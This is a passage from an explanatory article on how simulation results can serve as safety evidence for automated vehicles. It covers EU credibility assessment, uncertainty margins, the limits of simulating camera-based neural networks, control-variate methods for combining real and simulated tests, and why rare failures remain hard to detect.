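Validation compares the simulation with the real world. The manufacturer can compare rates (such as how often a sensor detects an object), quantities that change over time (such as speed) or events (such as the moment braking starts). For example, if ten real stops from 20 m/s average 25.3 m and the simulated distance is 25.0 m, the error of 0.3 m is within a tolerance of 0.5 m.

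The procedure allows the manufacturer to validate the vehicle, the sensors and the surroundings separately, or all of them together. Doing both is safer, because errors in different parts can cancel when the parts are tested together. A simulated car whose braking distance is 1 m too long and which detects the pedestrian 1 m too early would stop in the right place at one speed. At half that speed, the braking error would be about a quarter as large, and the two errors would no longer cancel.

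#### Uncertainty

The manufacturer next estimates the uncertainty in the input data, in the model's parameters and in its structure, and calculates how these affect the result. Suppose the deceleration has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s² and the speed one of 0.1 m/s. Their combined effect on the stopping distance is

√((25 × 0.3/8)² + (2 × 25 × 0.1/20)²) ≈ 0.97 m

A simulation that uses only the average values always shows the car stopping 1 m short of the pedestrian. Given the uncertainty in these values, the real car would fail to stop in time in about 15% of cases. To reduce that to 0.1%, the manufacturer would have to require a simulated margin of 3 m. The Commission expects manufacturers to add such safety margins.

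Anyone who uses simulation results as safety evidence should distinguish between variation that will always exist, such as differences between road surfaces, and uncertainty that more measurements would reduce, such as doubt about the average strength of a particular car's brakes.

Simulations with random elements must be exactly repeatable on demand. It would be hard to meet this requirement with the simulators that Amini and colleagues tested, because the results varied even with fixed random seeds.

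#### Range of validity

The assessment ends with the range of conditions in which the authority can rely on the simulation. If the manufacturer validated the brake model only on dry asphalt, for example, the range can't include wet roads.

This range also applies only to the versions of the tools the manufacturer assessed. Manufacturers therefore have to store every version they used for certification and record which one produced each result. They also have to explain why the people running the simulations are competent, although the authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgement on that point with its own.

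Siemens, which sells simulation software, reports that it worked through every step of the procedure for a valet parking system with the Dutch vehicle authority and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Driving slowly through a car park is one of the easier cases, but the exercise suggests that the procedure is usable.

#### A comparison with medical devices

Makers of medical devices face a similar question when they use simulation, for example to predict whether an implant will overheat in an MRI scanner. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on such models also starts with a statement of what the model will be used for. The amount of evidence it recommends depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could cause. However, heat in tissue follows known equations, so simulating it is more like simulating the car's brakes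 than testing its camera network.

### Do the rules cover camera images and learned components?

The European Commission's credibility procedure includes cameras among the sensor models that a manufacturer may validate, and gives the detection rate as a possible measure. The regulation's definitions also mention missed detections and low sun that dazzles cameras. But the credibility procedure doesn't mention machine learning, and the March 2026 amendment left it unchanged.

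The general steps still apply to a simulator that produces camera images, but several are much harder to carry out. For example, a sensitivity analysis of the brakes varies a handful of measured quantities, but engineers have no comparable list of quantities to vary for an image.

Extending the results to new conditions is also harder when testing a neural network. The Commission wants validation scenarios that ensure the tools "will perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". Physics gives reason to expect that a brake model tested at two speeds will behave the same way at speeds between them, but there is no comparable reason to expect a network that responds correctly to simulated pedestrians at noon and midnight to do so at dusk.

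The procedure also lets manufacturers reuse results from earlier assessments. That makes sense for a brake model if the brakes haven't changed. For camera images, fidelity depends on the network, so an earlier result may not hold after the network is retrained, even if the simulator is the same.

A manufacturer could close part of this gap by setting stricter rules for itself. It could collect 300 real images of pedestrians at dusk, reproduce each one in the simulator, and run the current network on both versions. If the network never detects a pedestrian in the simulated image that it misses in the real one, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than 1% of similar scenes. The manufacturer would have to repeat the comparison for every new network and for each other lighting condition.

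Two of the experts who spoke to Song and colleagues said that established safety arguments are harder to apply to complex learned systems, and none reported a general solution. More detailed UN guidance may help, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, the responsible working party was still reviewing a revised guidance document in September 2026.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

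A manufacturer with 100 real test drives and 10,000 simulated ones can combine them using the method of control variates, which uses the simulated drives to correct for chance variation in the real ones. Counting all the drives equally would let the simulator's errors dominate the result, and ignoring the simulated drives would discard information about the scenarios.

The manufacturer first runs n scenarios both in reality and in simulation, then runs k more in simulation only. All the scenarios have to come from the same distribution, so the manufacturer can't use scenes that a search selected for their difficulty. The estimate of the average real result is

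F̄ − β(Ḡ_paired − Ḡ_extra)

Here F̄ is the average real result, Ḡ_paired is the average simulated result on the same scenarios, Ḡ_extra is the average simulated result on the additional scenarios, and β is a weight.

Suppose the real car stops on average 2.0 m short of the obstacle in 100 scenarios. The simulated car stops 2.6 m short in the same scenarios and 2.4 m short in 10,000 others. The 100 scenarios were evidently a little easier than usual. With a weight of 0.8, the corrected estimate is

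2.0 − 0.8 × (2.6 − 2.4) = 1.84 m

The simulator's results are too optimistic by 0.6 m in the paired scenarios, but a constant error like this is harmless because it cancels out in the subtraction.

The best weight is

β = k/(k + n) × r × s_F/s_G

where r is the correlation between real and simulated results, and s_F and s_G are their standard deviations. With this weight, the variance of the estimate is

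(s_F²/n) × (1 − r² × k/(k + n))

Without simulation, it would be s_F²/n. As k grows, the variance therefore falls towards 1 − r² times its original value. The table shows how many real tests it would take to match the precision of 100 paired ones:

| Correlation r | 100 extra simulated runs | 1,000 extra | 10,000 extra | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 168 | 379 | 505 | 526 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 129 | 133 | 133 |
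| 0.1 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 |

After 10,000 simulated runs, more runs barely improve the precision of the estimate. Making the estimate much more precise requires more real tests or a simulator whose results correlate better with reality.

#### Applications to vehicles and robots

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method in three settings. It estimates closed-loop scores from open-loop scores, which take less compute, on the driving dataset nuPlan. It also uses a driving simulator to predict the performance of real vehicles, and a simulated four-legged robot to predict measurements on a real one. In all three settings, it reports less uncertainty than with the target measurements alone.

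Luo and colleagues also trained a function to predict the real result from the simulated one and from features of the scenario, such as the type of road. This can raise a low correlation, but the pairs used to train the function can't also be used in the estimate. Suppose a team uses 30 of its 100 pairs for training and the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The other 70 pairs are then worth about 137 real tests, only slightly more than the 133 that all 100 pairs were worth without the function. If the correlation rises only to 0.6, the 70 pairs are worth 109, and the team would have done better without the function. Their condition for a net gain seems to overlook this loss, because with very many simulated runs it requires only that the correlation rises. As they note, a team can avoid the problem by training the function on other data.

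Estimating the weight from only a few pairs is also risky. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), which includes experiments with a real robot arm, found that control variates work best when the correlation is high. But with few real tests, the estimated weight can be too optimistic, and the confidence intervals then contain the true value less often than they should. For example, with ten pairs of unrelated results, the measured correlation is above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in seven. The formula would then give a variance at least 25% lower, although the simulator contributed no information.

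### Why rare failures are the weak point

The method estimates an average, but a safety case must also address failures that hardly affect the average. Luo and colleagues say that measuring these extreme cases is critical, although it was not the focus of their work.

Suppose a real car fails in 10 of 10,000 scenarios, and the simulated car fails in 20, including five of those 10. The verdicts agree in 99.8% of scenarios, but the correlation between them is only about 0.35. At best, 100 paired tests would be as informative as about 114 real ones.

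Even that is optimistic, because 100 paired tests would contain no real failure about 90% of the time. All the real results would then be the same, the estimated weight would be zero, and the formulas would give a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty. The 3/p rule gives a more sensible answer: the failure rate is probably below 3%. The 10,000 simulated runs would not have improved that bound.

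Recording the stopping margin instead of a pass or fail verdict gives more information from each test, but it can hide rare collisions that the simulator misses. Suppose the simulated car stops on average 10 m short of the pedestrian, with a standard deviation of 2 m, and the real margin differs from the simulated one by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.9 m. The correlation between the simulated and real margins is then 0.91. Suppose also that in one scene in 1,000, at dusk, the real network detects the pedestrian too late and the car hits her because it needs another metre to stop, while the simulated car stops as usual. The correlation drops only to 0.90. The team could estimate the average margin to within about 0.2 m from 100 pairs of simulated and real tests and still have no sign that the simulator misses every one of these collisions.

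A team that suspects dusk is a problem can run more real tests there. If dusk accounts for 1% of driving and the car passes 60 real tests at dusk, the team can use the 3/p rule to bound the failure rate at dusk at 5%. Failures at dusk would then affect at most 0.05% of all driving scenarios. If the team spread the 60 tests over all conditions, it could only bound the overall failure rate at 5%. But the team has to know which conditions to suspect and how often they occur. A search in the simulator can suggest some conditions to test, unless the simulator makes them too easy.

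Real driving after approval can reveal failures the team did not suspect. The European Commission requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events without delay and to show each year that the vehicles' performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before they went on sale. A large fleet will meet more rare conditions than any test programme, and each failure gives engineers a real case to reproduce in the simulator. But this evidence arrives only after the cars are in traffic, so it can correct a safety case but can't replace the evidence needed to approve the cars.
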